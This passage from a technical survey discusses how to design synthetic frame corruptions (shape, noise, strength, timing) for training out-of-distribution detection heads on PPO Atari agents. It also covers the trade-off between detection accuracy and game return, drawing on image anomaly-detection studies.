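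A shared detection head creates another problem because PPO's clipping applies only to the playing loss. It doesn't limit how much the detection loss can change the shared features, and these changes also alter the action probabilities on clean frames. PPO usually goes over each batch several times, so the changes can accumulate. Unless the head is detached, it is sensible to compare the action probabilities on clean frames before and after each round of updates, and to stop early or reduce λ if they have moved too far.

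PPO also discards its data after each round. As the agent improves, it stops visiting the awkward positions that were common early on, so the head is trained on fewer clean examples of them. If the agent later returns to such a position, the head may give an inaccurate estimate for a clean frame. Since the detection loss doesn't require recent data, the program can store clean frames from all stages of training and use them to train only the head.

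## Choosing the shape, noise and timing of the corruption

A program that corrupts training frames needs settings for which part of the frame to alter, what pixel values to put there, how strong the change is and how many frames it lasts. Each setting affects what a detection head can learn and which shortcuts it can use. A shortcut is a clue that separates corrupted training frames from clean ones but is missing from other unfamiliar frames.

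### Evidence from game agents

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a game agent's detector on several corruption shapes or noise models and compares the results. The closest studies either corrupt frames only at test time or measure game score instead of detection.

In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) tested PPO agents on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. Their OOD scores came from disagreement between several estimates for the same frame, which they obtained with dropout, an ensemble and two related methods. They replaced frames with plain black or white ones, added noise of up to 50, 100 or 150 brightness levels out of 255, or hid parts of the screen behind a fixed mask. Disagreement was generally higher than on clean frames, but it was unreliable on plain black or white frames and under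 very heavy noise. They concluded that Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for OOD states, and for their main Atari tests they instead used recordings of people playing advanced levels.

Their conclusion is about test data, so it doesn't settle whether noise is useful for training. A detection head can train directly on black frames and heavy static and would then probably flag them, but nothing makes the members of an ensemble trained on clean frames disagree on those inputs.

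The Pong tests by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro provide a reference range for noise strength. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, their Gaussian noise had standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.38, and their impulse noise altered 3% to 27% of pixels. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) added increasingly severe noise to the observations of trained agents and found, with some caveats, that methods that represent the policy directly kept their scores better. A strength that suits a PPO agent may therefore be too high for a DQN.

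*Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (2022) hides everything outside a window that the agent can move. The window's size generally affected game scores more than its speed did. In the shooting game BeamRider, a 100-pixel window brought scores close to those of a random agent, because the agent could not see its own ship and the enemy ships at once. A 130-pixel window showed both, and the game became much easier to learn. So we can't predict much about a corruption's effect from its area unless we also know which objects it hides.

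### Corruption shapes

The entries in this table are inferences from how the frames look, not experimental results.

| Corruption shape | What the head can learn to detect | Shortcut it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | Static, fading and other changes to the entire screen | Average brightness or contrast |
| Rectangle | Unfamiliar content in one part of the screen | Straight edges and square corners |
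| Irregular blob | Unfamiliar content with a varied outline | A sharp boundary, or an area that never varies |
| Object-shaped mask | New, missing or misplaced sprites | The number of objects, or traces of the cutting |

If the corruption covers the whole frame, the head never has to find a small unfamiliar region in an otherwise normal picture. Corrupting only a rectangle forces it to do that and takes one line of code. The weakness of rectangles is that they always have four straight sides, though randomizing their height, width and angle helps a little.

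Irregular blobs usually come from Perlin noise. The program lays a coarse grid over the frame and gives each grid point a random direction. For each pixel, it computes how far the pixel lies along the directions of the four surrounding grid points and blends the four results smoothly. *Unraveling Normal Anatomy via Fluid-Driven Anomaly Randomization* (2025) draws synthetic anomalies on medical scans by keeping only the noise values above a chosen percentile. On an 84 × 84 frame, keeping the top 10% gives blobs that cover about 706 pixels in total. The grid spacing determines whether those pixels form one large blob or many specks. *3D-PNAS* (2025), which dents the surfaces of scanned objects in the same way, found that raising the noise scale changed the defects from large and smooth to small and frequent.

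An object-shaped mask has the outline of a sprite. The program can get it by subtracting an empty background from a frame with the sprite, and can then recolour, duplicate, move or erase the object. These corruptions come closest to the changes that matter in a game, such as a new kind of enemy, but they take work for each game, and a head trained on a few sprites may learn to recognize only those.

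Some corruptions also produce familiar frames. A black rectangle over Breakout's bricks can look like a gap made by the ball, and a Seaquest frame with an enemy erased looks like one in which the agent has shot it. Labelling such frames as unfamiliar trains the head to raise false alarms. Designers can avoid most of these false alarms by looking through a few hundred corrupted frames before training.

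### Noise models

| Noise model | How the program generates it | What the head can learn to detect | Shortcut it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Adds a draw from a bell curve to each pixel | Static and grain | Differences between neighbouring pixels |
| Uniform | Adds a value between −a and a, all equally likely | Grain with a limit on each change | The same as Gaussian |
| Salt-and-pepper | Sets randomly chosen pixels to black or white | Dead pixels and transmission errors | Isolated extreme values |
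| Smooth, such as Perlin | Adds slowly varying values from a coarse random grid | Stains, shadows and uneven lighting | Gradual shading, which flat game graphics lack |
| Constant colour | Gives the whole region one value | Blocked or missing parts of the screen | A brightness that the game never uses |
| Pasted texture | Copies part of a photograph | New content with a structure of its own | More fine detail than the game has |
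| Patch from another frame | Copies a region from elsewhere in the same game | Ordinary content in the wrong place | Mismatched edges |
| Patch from another game | Copies a region from a different game | New sprites and backgrounds | A different palette or drawing style |

The uniform and Gaussian noise are nearly the same. Uniform noise between −a and a has a standard deviation of a/√3, so noise between −0.173 and 0.173 matches Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A head that trains on one and detects the other has hardly generalized.

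Many of the shortcuts are easier in Atari frames than in photographs. Most of a Breakout frame is flat black, and the rest has only a handful of brightness values, plus some intermediate ones at edges after shrinking. If noise produces new values, a detector can therefore easily recognize it from a single pixel. Patches from another frame of the same game avoid this problem because all their values are familiar and only the arrangement can be wrong.

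Despite that advantage, copying patches can leave a Breakout frame unchanged. If 80% of possible patch positions are entirely black, then 64% of random copies paste black onto black, and the unchanged frame is still labeled "unfamiliar". The program should compare each corrupted frame with the original and pick new positions if too few pixels have changed.

The edges of any pasted patch can give it away, but blending can hide them. NSA, an industrial inspection method described in *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025), uses Poisson image editing to blend each patch seamlessly into its surroundings. In a flat-coloured game, however, smooth blending could itself be a clue, because sprites normally have hard edges. Using both blended and hard-edged patches would make either clue less reliable.

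### Matching the strength

A fair comparison of shapes needs a common measure of strength. One option is the sum of the squared differences between the clean and corrupted pixels. An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every pixel gives an expected sum of 7,056 × 0.1² = 70.56. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 on only a 12 × 12 patch, about 2% of the frame, gives the same expected sum, 144 × 0.7² = 70.56.

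If the noise in the patch had a standard deviation of only 0.1, its expected squared size would be 1.44, or 49 times smaller. If an experiment at that setting found whole-frame noise easier to detect than patches, the result would mostly reflect the difference in noise strength.

These figures hold before the program clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. On a mid-grey background of 0.5, clipping affects almost half of the values in the patch and reduces the expected squared size from 70.56 to about 23, while the whole-frame noise hardly changes. The squared size of noise in a 12 × 12 patch on mid-grey cannot exceed 144 × 0.25 = 36, because no pixel can change by more than 0.5. Matching the patch noise on that background would therefore require reducing the standard deviation of the whole-frame noise to about 0.057. On black, clipping removes all the negative noise, and the expected squared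 sizes become 35.3 for the whole frame and 26.4 for the patch.

Shrinking the frame has a similar effect. Atari frames are 210 × 160 pixels. If the program adds independent noise at full size and then shrinks the frame to 84 × 84 by averaging, each new pixel averages nearly five old ones, so a standard deviation of 0.1 drops to about 0.046. A solid patch, however, keeps almost all its strength. It is therefore better to measure the squared size on the final frame the agent receives, then adjust the noise until the averages match.

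Corruptions matched for size can still differ in difficulty. On a black background, a flat 12 × 12 patch with a brightness of 0.7 also has a squared size of 70.56, and 71 isolated white pixels have nearly the same. These corruptions look nothing alike, and one that covers the ball matters more to the agent than one that doesn't. Researchers could instead match corruptions by how much they change the agent's action probabilities, although this would leave out changes that the agent ignores. Reporting results at several strengths makes the comparison less dependent on either measure.

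Varying the corruption's strength during training seems better than fixing it. With a pasted texture, the simplest way is to vary its opacity β. Each altered pixel then becomes (1 − β) times its old value plus β times the texture's value. For an old value of 0.2 and a texture value of 0.8, β = 0.1 gives 0.26 and β = 1 gives 0.8. The squared change in pixel value is proportional to β², so it is 1% as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

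### Timing and labels in a frame stack

A corrupted frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so the program needs a rule for labelling each decision. Suppose the program corrupts only frame 10, marked here with an asterisk.

| Decision | Frames in the stack | Label if any frame counts | Label if only the newest counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7, 8, 9, 10* | 1 | 1 |
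| 11 | 8, 9, 10*, 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 9, 10*, 11, 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 10*, 11, 12, 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 0 | 0 |

The right label depends on what the alarm should mean. All four affected stacks need the label 1 if it means that the agent is acting on contaminated input, but only the first does if it means that the screen is corrupted now. A head with four outputs, one per frame, could detect both conditions. If a detector of contaminated input were trained with labels based only on the newest frame, three of the four stacks affected by a one-frame corruption would have the wrong label. For a corruption lasting 20 frames, it would be 3 out of 23.

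Stacking also makes the label 1 more common. If the program corrupts each frame independently with probability q, the share of affected stacks is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. Corrupting 10% of frames affects 34% of stacks, and affecting 25% of stacks requires a q of about 7%.

The usual Atari preprocessing can remove a corruption before the agent sees it. The agent's action repeats for four screen frames, and the program builds one observation from the last two by taking the brighter value of each pixel. A corruption that appears in only one of the first two screen frames never reaches the agent, so its label should be 0. A dark patch in only one of the last two can vanish as well. The safest way to set a label is to compare the final observation with the one the same frames would have produced without corruption.

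#### Flicker and persistent patches

Flickering noise has new random values in every frame, while a persistent patch keeps the same values for many frames. Flicker is easy to detect by subtracting one frame from the next, because parts of the background that should stay still keep changing. The same subtraction cancels a persistent patch, except when the patch appears, disappears or covers a moving object. A head trained only on flicker may therefore learn to detect changes between frames and give a motionless patch a low score.

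One formula covers the range from pure flicker to a frozen pattern. The noise in frame t is n_t = ρn_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²)e_t, where e_t is new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and ρ is between 0 and 1. The noise always has standard deviation σ, but the difference between successive frames has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ at 0.1, this is 0.141 for pure flicker (ρ = 0), 0.032 at ρ = 0.95 and zero for a frozen pattern (ρ = 1).

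Nasvytis and colleagues argue that anomalies correlated over time have received too little attention, and their experiments suggest that leading detectors fail to identify them. Their detector, DEXTER, computes summary features from the time series of observations and passes them to an ensemble of isolation forests, which score a case by how few random splits are needed to separate it from the rest. They report that DEXTER reliably identified the anomalies in their benchmark.

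A head that receives only four frames cannot distinguish a patch that has lasted four frames from one that has lasted 400. Detecting longer patterns requires a network with memory, or a rule that combines scores over time. Within a four-frame stack, an unbroken run of corrupted frames can occur in only ten ways, such as the newest frame alone, the middle two, or all four. The program should include all ten. Many implementations would apply one patch to the whole stack for convenience, but then the head never trains on a stack in which a corruption has just begun. It might not respond until the patch fills the stack, three decisions or about a fifth of a second late.

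### Why obvious noise can transfer badly

Suppose a Breakout agent's head trains on clean frames and frames covered in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Neighbouring pixels in the black background are identical in a clean frame but differ by 0.056 on average in a noisy one, after clipping. That average barely varies from frame to frame because there are thousands of pairs. One small filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels can therefore classify nearly every training frame correctly. Average brightness would also help, since clipped noise can only make a black background brighter.

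Once the network has learned to use such a clue, further training does little to teach it another. The gradient of the binary cross-entropy with respect to the logit is the estimated probability minus the label. For a corrupted frame, labelled 1, the gradient is −0.4 when the estimate is 0.6 and −0.001 when it is 0.999. The training signal becomes 400 times weaker even though the head has learned nothing about which objects belong on the screen or where.

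A recoloured paddle or a new enemy does not make neighbouring background pixels differ, so the head may classify those frames as familiar even if its training accuracy is 99.9%. Accuracy that high may be a reason to make the corruption harder to detect.

Making the corruption harder to detect helps only up to a point. If it becomes almost invisible, the labels turn into noise and the head may start flagging ordinary frames. The most useful corruptions seem to be those that are detectable, but not with a single filter.

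### Evidence from image anomaly detection

The results below all come from networks that inspect photographs, mostly of manufactured objects. Unlike game agents, these networks do not choose actions or affect what they see next. The results are still the best available comparisons of corruption shape and noise model, because the researchers trained the networks on synthetic changes and tested them on real ones.

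#### CutPaste

Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, trained a network to separate normal photographs from altered copies. To make a copy, they cut a rectangle out of the image, sometimes rotated it or changed its colours slightly, and pasted it back at a random position. After training, they fitted a Gaussian to the network's features on normal images and scored new images by Mahalanobis distance, rather than by the network's own estimate of whether an image was altered. They tested the method on MVTec, which contains 15 kinds of object and surface with real defects such as cracks and scratches.

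Their results allow a comparison of two shapes and two fills. The figures are average AUROC.

| | Larger rectangle | Long thin rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour | 0.761 | 0.850 |
| Patch from the same image | 0.909 | 0.935 |

The fill mattered more than the shape. Replacing random colour with a copied patch raised AUROC by 0.148 in the larger rectangle and by 0.085 in the thin one. The thin shape raised AUROC by 0.089 with random colour but only by 0.026 with a copied patch, so the benefit of each choice depended on the other. A plain grey rectangle did worst, with an AUROC of 0.713. Li and colleagues suggest that grey rectangles are too easy to spot and that the network may have learned a naive solution. Their ranking fits this explanation, but they did not examine what the network had learned.

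Training on both copied shapes raised AUROC to 0.943, and labelling them as separate classes raised it further to 0.952. This suggests giving a game agent's detection head one output per family of corruption instead of a single yes-or-no output.

Some bad failures don't show up in the averages. On photographs of screws, the grey rectangle gave an AUROC of 0.176 and the thin coloured one 0.113, so defective screws usually scored as more normal than good ones. The larger copied patch reached only 0.544, while the thin copied patch reached 0.837. A corruption that works well on average across games could fail just as badly on one of them.

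The network also handled unseen shapes. On synthetic digits, ellipses and hearts pasted onto normal images, the version with both patches averaged 0.983, against 0.815 for the version trained on grey rectangles. But the method did not transfer to a different kind of anomaly. When one class of small photographs was normal and nine other classes were unfamiliar, training on copied patches gave 0.694, while training a network to recognize rotated images gave 0.913. On the factory defects, rotation did worse than copied patches, at only 0.731. By analogy, a head trained on local patches might find a strange object in Ms. Pac-Man but miss an unfamiliar maze.

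#### DRÆM

Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, used Perlin noise for the shape of the corruption and textures for its content. They thresholded the noise at a random level, changed the texture with three random operations, such as shifts in brightness or colour, and pasted it in with an opacity between 0.1 and 1. One network then learned to restore the original image. A second received both the corrupted image and the restored one and marked the altered pixels.

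The complete method had an average AUROC of 0.980 on MVTec. These are the results after changing one part at a time:

| Change to the method | AUROC for detecting a defect |
|---|---|
| Larger photograph collection as the texture source | 0.979 |
| Fixed opacity and no changes to the textures | 0.974 |
| Rectangles instead of Perlin shapes | 0.969 |
| Flat random colours instead of textures | 0.962 |
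| No restoring network | 0.939 |

This evidence suggests that irregular shapes help but are far from essential. Fewer than ten textures made the corruption varied enough for strong results when the program changed their appearance and opacity.

Flat colours hurt CutPaste badly but DRÆM only slightly, probably because DRÆM's restoring network lets the detector compare the image with a restored, normal version instead of learning what the corruption looks like. Removing that network lowered AUROC more than any change to the corruption did, and Zavrtanik and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the simulated anomalies. A simple detection head on a game agent can't make this comparison, so it may be more sensitive to the choice of corruption than DRÆM was. *GRD-Net* (2026) still uses DRÆM's combination of Perlin shapes and two networks for industrial inspection.

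DRÆM had particular difficulty detecting missing parts, such as a cut lead on a transistor, because the exposed background was familiar. The same problem arises in a game if the ball or an enemy disappears. Pasting things onto frames doesn't train the head to detect missing objects, so the training set would also need frames with objects erased, provided that those frames could not occur in ordinary play.

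#### Virtual outlier synthesis

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoided having to choose how to corrupt pixels by making outliers from features instead. Their networks find and classify objects in photographs. During training, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class, using one covariance matrix for all classes. They drew 10,000 random points from each Gaussian, kept the least likely one from each, and trained the network to separate these points from real features.

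The selected points are not very extreme, which makes them hard examples near the boundary of the familiar data. If a game agent's 512 features were exactly Gaussian, a typical familiar frame would be at a Mahalanobis distance of about 22.6 from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 samples would be at about 25.4, or 12% further away.

Du and colleagues compared several sources of outliers using the same network design. Real photographs gave the highest AUROC, at 0.902. Their own method reached 0.887, and pure Gaussian noise in place of features reached 0.860. Adding Gaussian noise to real features gave 0.680, considerably worse than the 0.837 from an energy score on a network trained without any outliers. The researchers argue that outliers can be too trivial to teach the network much, or too close to familiar data to separate from it. The results fit this explanation, but this comparison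 used only one network design and one pair of datasets.

For a PPO agent, actions could replace classes, as in MDX. These outliers have no shape, noise model or timing, so they would be a useful control. If they worked as well as corrupted frames on held-out shifts, there would be little point in tuning the corruption. But like the feature outliers of Peng and colleagues, they cannot train the network's early layers directly.

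### A plan for comparing the choices

To compare these choices on game agents, researchers could start from a baseline of irregular blobs of varying size, filled with patches from other frames of the same game, with random opacity and all ten timing patterns. This baseline is a guess based on the image results. They would then change one choice at a time and keep the rest fixed, including the share of corrupted stacks and, except when testing strength, the average squared size of the corruption on the final frame.

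Four shapes, eight noise models, three strength settings and four timing settings give 384 combinations. Changing one choice at a time takes 16 heads per agent, one for the baseline and 15 for the variants. If the heads are detached, a study of ten agents needs only ten full training runs. The two or three most promising settings can then be tested with a shared head, which takes much more compute.

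The weakness of this plan is that the effect of a shape can depend on the fill, as the CutPaste figures show. A small follow-up that tests each of two shapes with each of two noise models would detect that kind of dependence.

Researchers should also group the noise models into families by the shortcut a detector would likely learn from them, before dividing them between training and testing. Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise all create differences between neighbouring pixels, so they belong together. Smooth shading, flat colours, pasted textures and game patches could form the other families. Each head would train on four families and be tested on the fifth, with each family held out in turn. The final test would still use held-out changes to the game itself, such as recoloured sprites.

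Two simple checks can expose shortcuts early. The first is to train a tiny classifier on only the average brightness and the average difference between neighbouring pixels. If it separates corrupted frames from clean ones almost perfectly, the full network can do the same without learning anything more useful. The second is to cut out a patch and paste it back in the same place, using the program that makes the corrupted frames. The frame should be unchanged, so a higher score means that the head is responding to some trace of the editing.

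Finally, every comparison needs several independently trained agents. Suppose one noise model beats another by an average AUROC of 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between agents. With five agents, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.10, so the first noise model may be no better than the second. With ten agents and the same mean and standard deviation, it runs from about 0.004 to 0.076. The results for each game should also appear separately, since a detector could fail on one game as badly as CutPaste did on screws without much effect on the average.

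## Balancing game score against detection accuracy

A corruption that gives excellent detection may also make the agent play worse, so researchers need to measure both game score and detection accuracy for every setting they try. A detached detection head can't change the agent's moves by itself, but the score may drop if the design lets the detection loss update the agent's network, puts corrupted frames into live play, or interrupts the game when the detector raises an alarm.

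### How detection training can lower return

Detection training can lower return in at least five ways, and each needs a different remedy. The signs in this table are inferences from how training works, because no experiment on game agents appears to have separated these causes.

| Cause | Sign in the training curves | Design that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting gradients | Clean return rises more slowly as λ grows | Detached head |
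| Too little network capacity | Both losses level off too high, and a wider network lowers both | Separate detector network |
| Fewer clean frames | Return lags when plotted against all frames, but not against clean frames | Corrupted copies, with the originals kept for learning to play |
| Corruption that hides what the agent needs | Return is much lower on corrupted episodes than on clean ones | Live play on clean frames only |
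| False alarms | Return drops only when alarms can interrupt play | Higher threshold or a milder response |

The usual training curve shows return on the episodes the agent is learning from, so it mixes the effects of several of these causes. It is better to freeze the weights at regular intervals and measure return separately on clean episodes, corrupted episodes, and clean episodes with the alarm connected.

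#### Conflicting gradients

A loss's gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Suppose that, for two weights in the shared layers, the playing loss has a gradient of (3, 1) and the detection loss has a gradient of (−2, 1). If the detection loss is multiplied by λ and added to the playing loss, the combined gradient is (3 − 2λ, 1 + λ). For a small step, the playing loss falls in proportion to the dot product of this gradient and (3, 1), which is 10 − 5λ. At λ = 0.5, the playing loss falls 25% less than it would without a detector. At λ = 2 it stops falling, and above 2 it rises.

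PPO agents often have a version of this problem even without a detector. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy needs features for choosing actions, while the value estimate needs features for predicting returns. If the value loss dominates, the features in their shared layers may predict returns well but be poor for improving the policy. A detection head on the same layers adds a third objective.

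An extra objective can also help. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that giving the network additional things to predict, called auxiliary tasks, has often improved learning speed and performance. In one study it describes, agents that learned to predict depth did significantly better than agents that received the depth map as an input. But depth is useful for moving around, while recognizing a pasted patch is less obviously useful for playing Breakout.

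*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) proposes using the auxiliary loss only when its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the main one. It mostly studies auxiliary tasks that help at first and hurt later. In the example above, the cosine between the two gradients is −0.71, so this rule would skip the detection update. If the gradients conflicted at nearly every step, however, the shared layers would learn almost nothing from the corrupted frames. A milder rule removes only the part of the detection gradient that opposes the playing gradient. That leaves (−0.5, 1.5), whose dot product with the playing gradient (3, 1) is zero, so a small step along it hardly affects the playing loss.

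Obvious static interferes very little with learning the game because its detection gradients soon become tiny. Corruptions that are harder to detect keep producing large gradients, so the settings that seem most promising for detection may also reduce return the most.

#### Capacity and lost information

Even if the two gradients rarely conflict, 512 features may be too few for both playing the game and detection. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a related problem, in which an agent's network gradually loses its ability to fit new targets during training. A detection loss could make this worse by using up features the agent would later need for unfamiliar stages of the game. Doubling the width of the shared layers is a simple test. If the drop in return disappears, capacity was probably part of the problem, although a wider network can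 also reduce conflict between gradients.

The effect of losing clean frames is easier to calculate. If a program corrupts 25% of the incoming observations and excludes them from the playing loss, the agent needs 13.3 million observations to learn from 10 million clean ones. Its learning curve should look like the ordinary one stretched by a third along the observation axis. Corrupting copies instead avoids this problem because the agent can still learn from all the original observations.

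Corruption during live play can do more lasting damage. If a patch covers the ball just before it reaches the paddle, luck partly determines whether the agent returns it. PPO then raises the probability of some lucky guesses and lowers the probability of some sensible moves. Longer training averages out part of this noise, but it can't help the agent see a ball that is missing from all four frames in its stack.

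False alarms lower the agent's score even if it has learned perfectly. Suppose familiar episodes have an average return of 100, and a human takes over after each false alarm, when the agent has collected 50. If the detector interrupts 4% of familiar episodes, the agent's average return falls to 98. The training curve would not show this loss if the alarm was off during training.

### Data augmentation and detection

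Data augmentation randomly changes training inputs while keeping the correct answer the same, so that the network learns to ignore the changes. This can conflict with a detection head, which has to detect many of the same changes.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, passed each observation through a small convolutional network with random weights before the agent received it. This changed the image but left its layout largely intact, and the agent learned features that varied little between the changed versions. They tested the method on CoinRun, on a three-dimensional exploration game in DeepMind Lab, and on robot control, and report that it significantly outperformed other regularization and augmentation methods.

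RAD, a method from 2020, trains agents on frames altered in various simple ways. One alteration, the random crop, cuts a slightly smaller window from a random position in the frame. This shifts the whole picture by a few pixels, and the agent learns to ignore such shifts. That helps an agent that has memorized exact screen positions, but it might also teach the network to discard the information a detector needs to notice a shifted display. Random crops conflict less directly with detecting the sideways shift of the shields in Space Invaders, because the shields move relative to everything else, whereas a crop moves the whole picture.

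#### Whether augmentation raises the score

Augmentation does not always improve play. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several ways of using random convolutions on Procgen games. RAD computes the playing loss on the altered frames. DrAC computes it on clean frames and adds a penalty if the policy or value estimate changes on the altered copy. The table gives average returns on backgrounds not seen in training.

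| Game | PPO without augmentation | RAD | DrAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 6.96 | 6.08 | 7.21 |
| Jumper | 6.85 | 6.74 | 7.97 |
| Ninja | 6.29 | 6.22 | 6.18 |

Relative to plain PPO, RAD averaged 0.95 and DrAC 1.06. The evidence is weak because most of DrAC's advantage over plain PPO comes from Jumper and some standard deviations exceed 0.5. Still, it suggests that using altered frames in the playing loss can lower return, and that putting them in a separate loss term can be safer. This fits the advice to keep corrupted copies out of the playing loss, although neither method trains a detector.

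#### The same picture with two labels

Later work still uses augmentations that closely resemble detection training. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixes each observation with a photograph in equal parts, a method called random overlay. This is the same as the pasted-texture corruption at 50% opacity, applied to the whole frame. Training with random overlay teaches the agent to act as if the photograph weren't there, while detection training would label the same frame "unfamiliar".

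As with playing through corruption, the network can meet both requirements if the augmentation makes only the action probabilities match, not the features. Even then, an ensemble may have trouble because its members learn to give similar estimates on altered frames, which makes their disagreement a weaker sign of alteration.

This effect probably spreads mainly to changes that resemble the training augmentation. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) built a measure of how alike two image changes are and found that image classifiers became robust mainly to corruptions that resembled their training augmentations. Robustness fell significantly on dissimilar corruptions. The 2025 study of visual control shows a similar pattern for agents. Random convolution did better when the test changed colours, and random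 overlay did better when the test put videos in the background. By analogy, random convolution should harm detection of recoloured sprites more than detection of altered physics.

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same image change can be useful whether training treats the result as a copy of the original or as a different image. It used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. Earlier work had found that treating a rotated image as a copy of the original sometimes made the features worse. *CSI* instead treated it as a different image and added a small output that predicted the rotation.

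They then tested CSI with one class of CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar. The average AUROC was 0.943, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method. Separating rotated from unrotated images significantly improved detection but did not improve the features for ordinary classification. Features that are good for detecting unfamiliar images may therefore not help with the main task.

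Tack and colleagues also give a way to choose which changes to label as unfamiliar. They first train a network without these labels and measure how well its OOD score separates normal images from altered ones. Changes with a high AUROC worked better as examples of unfamiliar images. A game researcher could run the same test on an agent trained only on normal frames, but should also measure how each change affects return. If Freeway cars in a new colour were easy to detect but the agent could learn to play well with them, training it to accept them would probably be more useful than labelling them as unfamiliar.

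#### Deciding what to ignore

One reading of the definition in the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) is that OOD detection should find inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalize. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds that changes in appearance range from harmless corruptions to ones that make the task impossible, with no universal boundary between them. In Breakout, a faint stain on the screen is near the harmless end of this range, while completely hiding the ball is at the impossible end.

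The same corruption can serve different roles depending on its strength. For example, a program could use static with a standard deviation below 0.05 as augmentation and label static above 0.15 as unfamiliar. It would skip the range in between to avoid treating nearly identical frames in opposite ways. Setting these limits would require measuring the agent's return at each strength, and they would differ between games. Nobody appears to have tried this with a game agent.

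Leaving mild changes out of both lists also has a drawback. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading image detectors rely heavily on changes in appearance and can easily mistake an altered image of a familiar class for an image of an unfamiliar class. A game detector with the same weakness would raise alarms over small display faults that the agent could handle.

### Why uncertainty training can make an agent fragile

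The conflict between detection and robustness is especially clear for designs that penalize confident choices on corrupted frames. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, derived a limit on how robust an image classifier can be when it gives uncertain answers on unfamiliar images. (This is a different group from the one that designed MDX.) For K classes, their bound is

E ≥ C − √2 · √(L − log K) − 2d.

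Here E is the classifier's expected loss on images of familiar classes whose appearance has changed, such as noisy photographs. L is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution on images of unfamiliar classes, d measures how differently the classifier can behave on the two kinds of image, and C is a constant for the given classifiers and data. Training for detection lowers L towards log K, which shrinks the middle term and raises the lowest possible loss on the altered images of familiar classes.

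If a four-class classifier started out like the four-action policy in the earlier example, training could lower L from 1.84 to log K, which is 1.39. The middle term would fall from about 0.95 to zero, raising the lower bound by the same amount. The bound is of little use when d is large, because it can fall below zero and a loss can't be negative. So the conflict matters most when the unfamiliar images are similar to the noisy familiar ones, which is likely if both are made by corrupting frames from the same game.

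The researchers compared eight detection methods by their detection errors and by their classification errors on noisy familiar images. All six existing methods that use special training for detection made more classification errors than the baseline, which doesn't use it. Some lost about 15% of their accuracy under slight noise. The researchers' own method separates the uncertainty that signals unfamiliar classes from the rest of the network's uncertainty, and they report that it improved detection without reducing robustness.

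*The Best of Both Worlds* also argues that training a network to give unfamiliar inputs high energy makes its predictions less certain, because of how gradient descent changes the weights. This weakens the case for using an energy score to avoid changing a PPO agent's moves. Adding the same number to every action score would preserve the moves, but training may not change the scores that way. Researchers would need to compare the action probabilities on corrupted frames before and after detection training.

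### Return and detection in MDX's online tests

MDX, the Mahalanobis-distance detector, is one of the few detectors whose published tests cover both game return and detection during training. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the early version of the MDX paper, describes these online tests on six Atari games, including Breakout, Asterix and Space Invaders. An agent learned from eight copies of a game running in parallel. The first half of training had no outliers, and the second half had outliers in four of the copies. Further tests on Breakout had outliers in two, four or six copies.

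The detector deletes the observations it flags, and the program refits it as the agent improves, so one mistake can lead to others. If the detector wrongly rejects an unusual but normal pattern of bricks, similar patterns will be missing from the data for its next fit, and it may keep rejecting them. The framework uses two detectors, which can limit such errors because neither one alone determines what counts as familiar.

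The results for return, accuracy and F1 are shown as curves over training, with no final values to compare. The contamination ratio also affects what accuracy and F1 mean. If every observation from a contaminated copy is an outlier, a detector that flags everything has an accuracy of 25% and an F1 of 0.40 with two contaminated copies, and an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.86 with six. A rise in either measure as contamination increases is therefore not evidence of better detection.

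Reward was not strongly correlated with detection performance, according to an appendix. This is plausible because PPO averages over many observations and may learn well even if the detector misses some mild noise.

These tests measure how well a detector protects learning from bad frames. A higher return with the detector than without it shows that filtering helps when the data are contaminated, but it doesn't show how much a detection head reduces returns, if at all, on clean data. To measure that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents on clean games, with and without the detection loss, and compare their returns.

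### Tuning the loss weight and the corrupted share

No published study of game agents appears to report return and AUROC together while varying λ or the share of corrupted frames. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro wrote in 2021 that researchers usually focus on performance and often don't report their models' uncertainty. Even in image classification, accuracy is a weak predictor of detection performance. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), two classifiers trained with different augmentations, AutoAugment and NoisyMix, had almost the same accuracy (77.5% and 77.1%). Their average AUROCs were 0.895 and 0.864, with wide variation around both averages.

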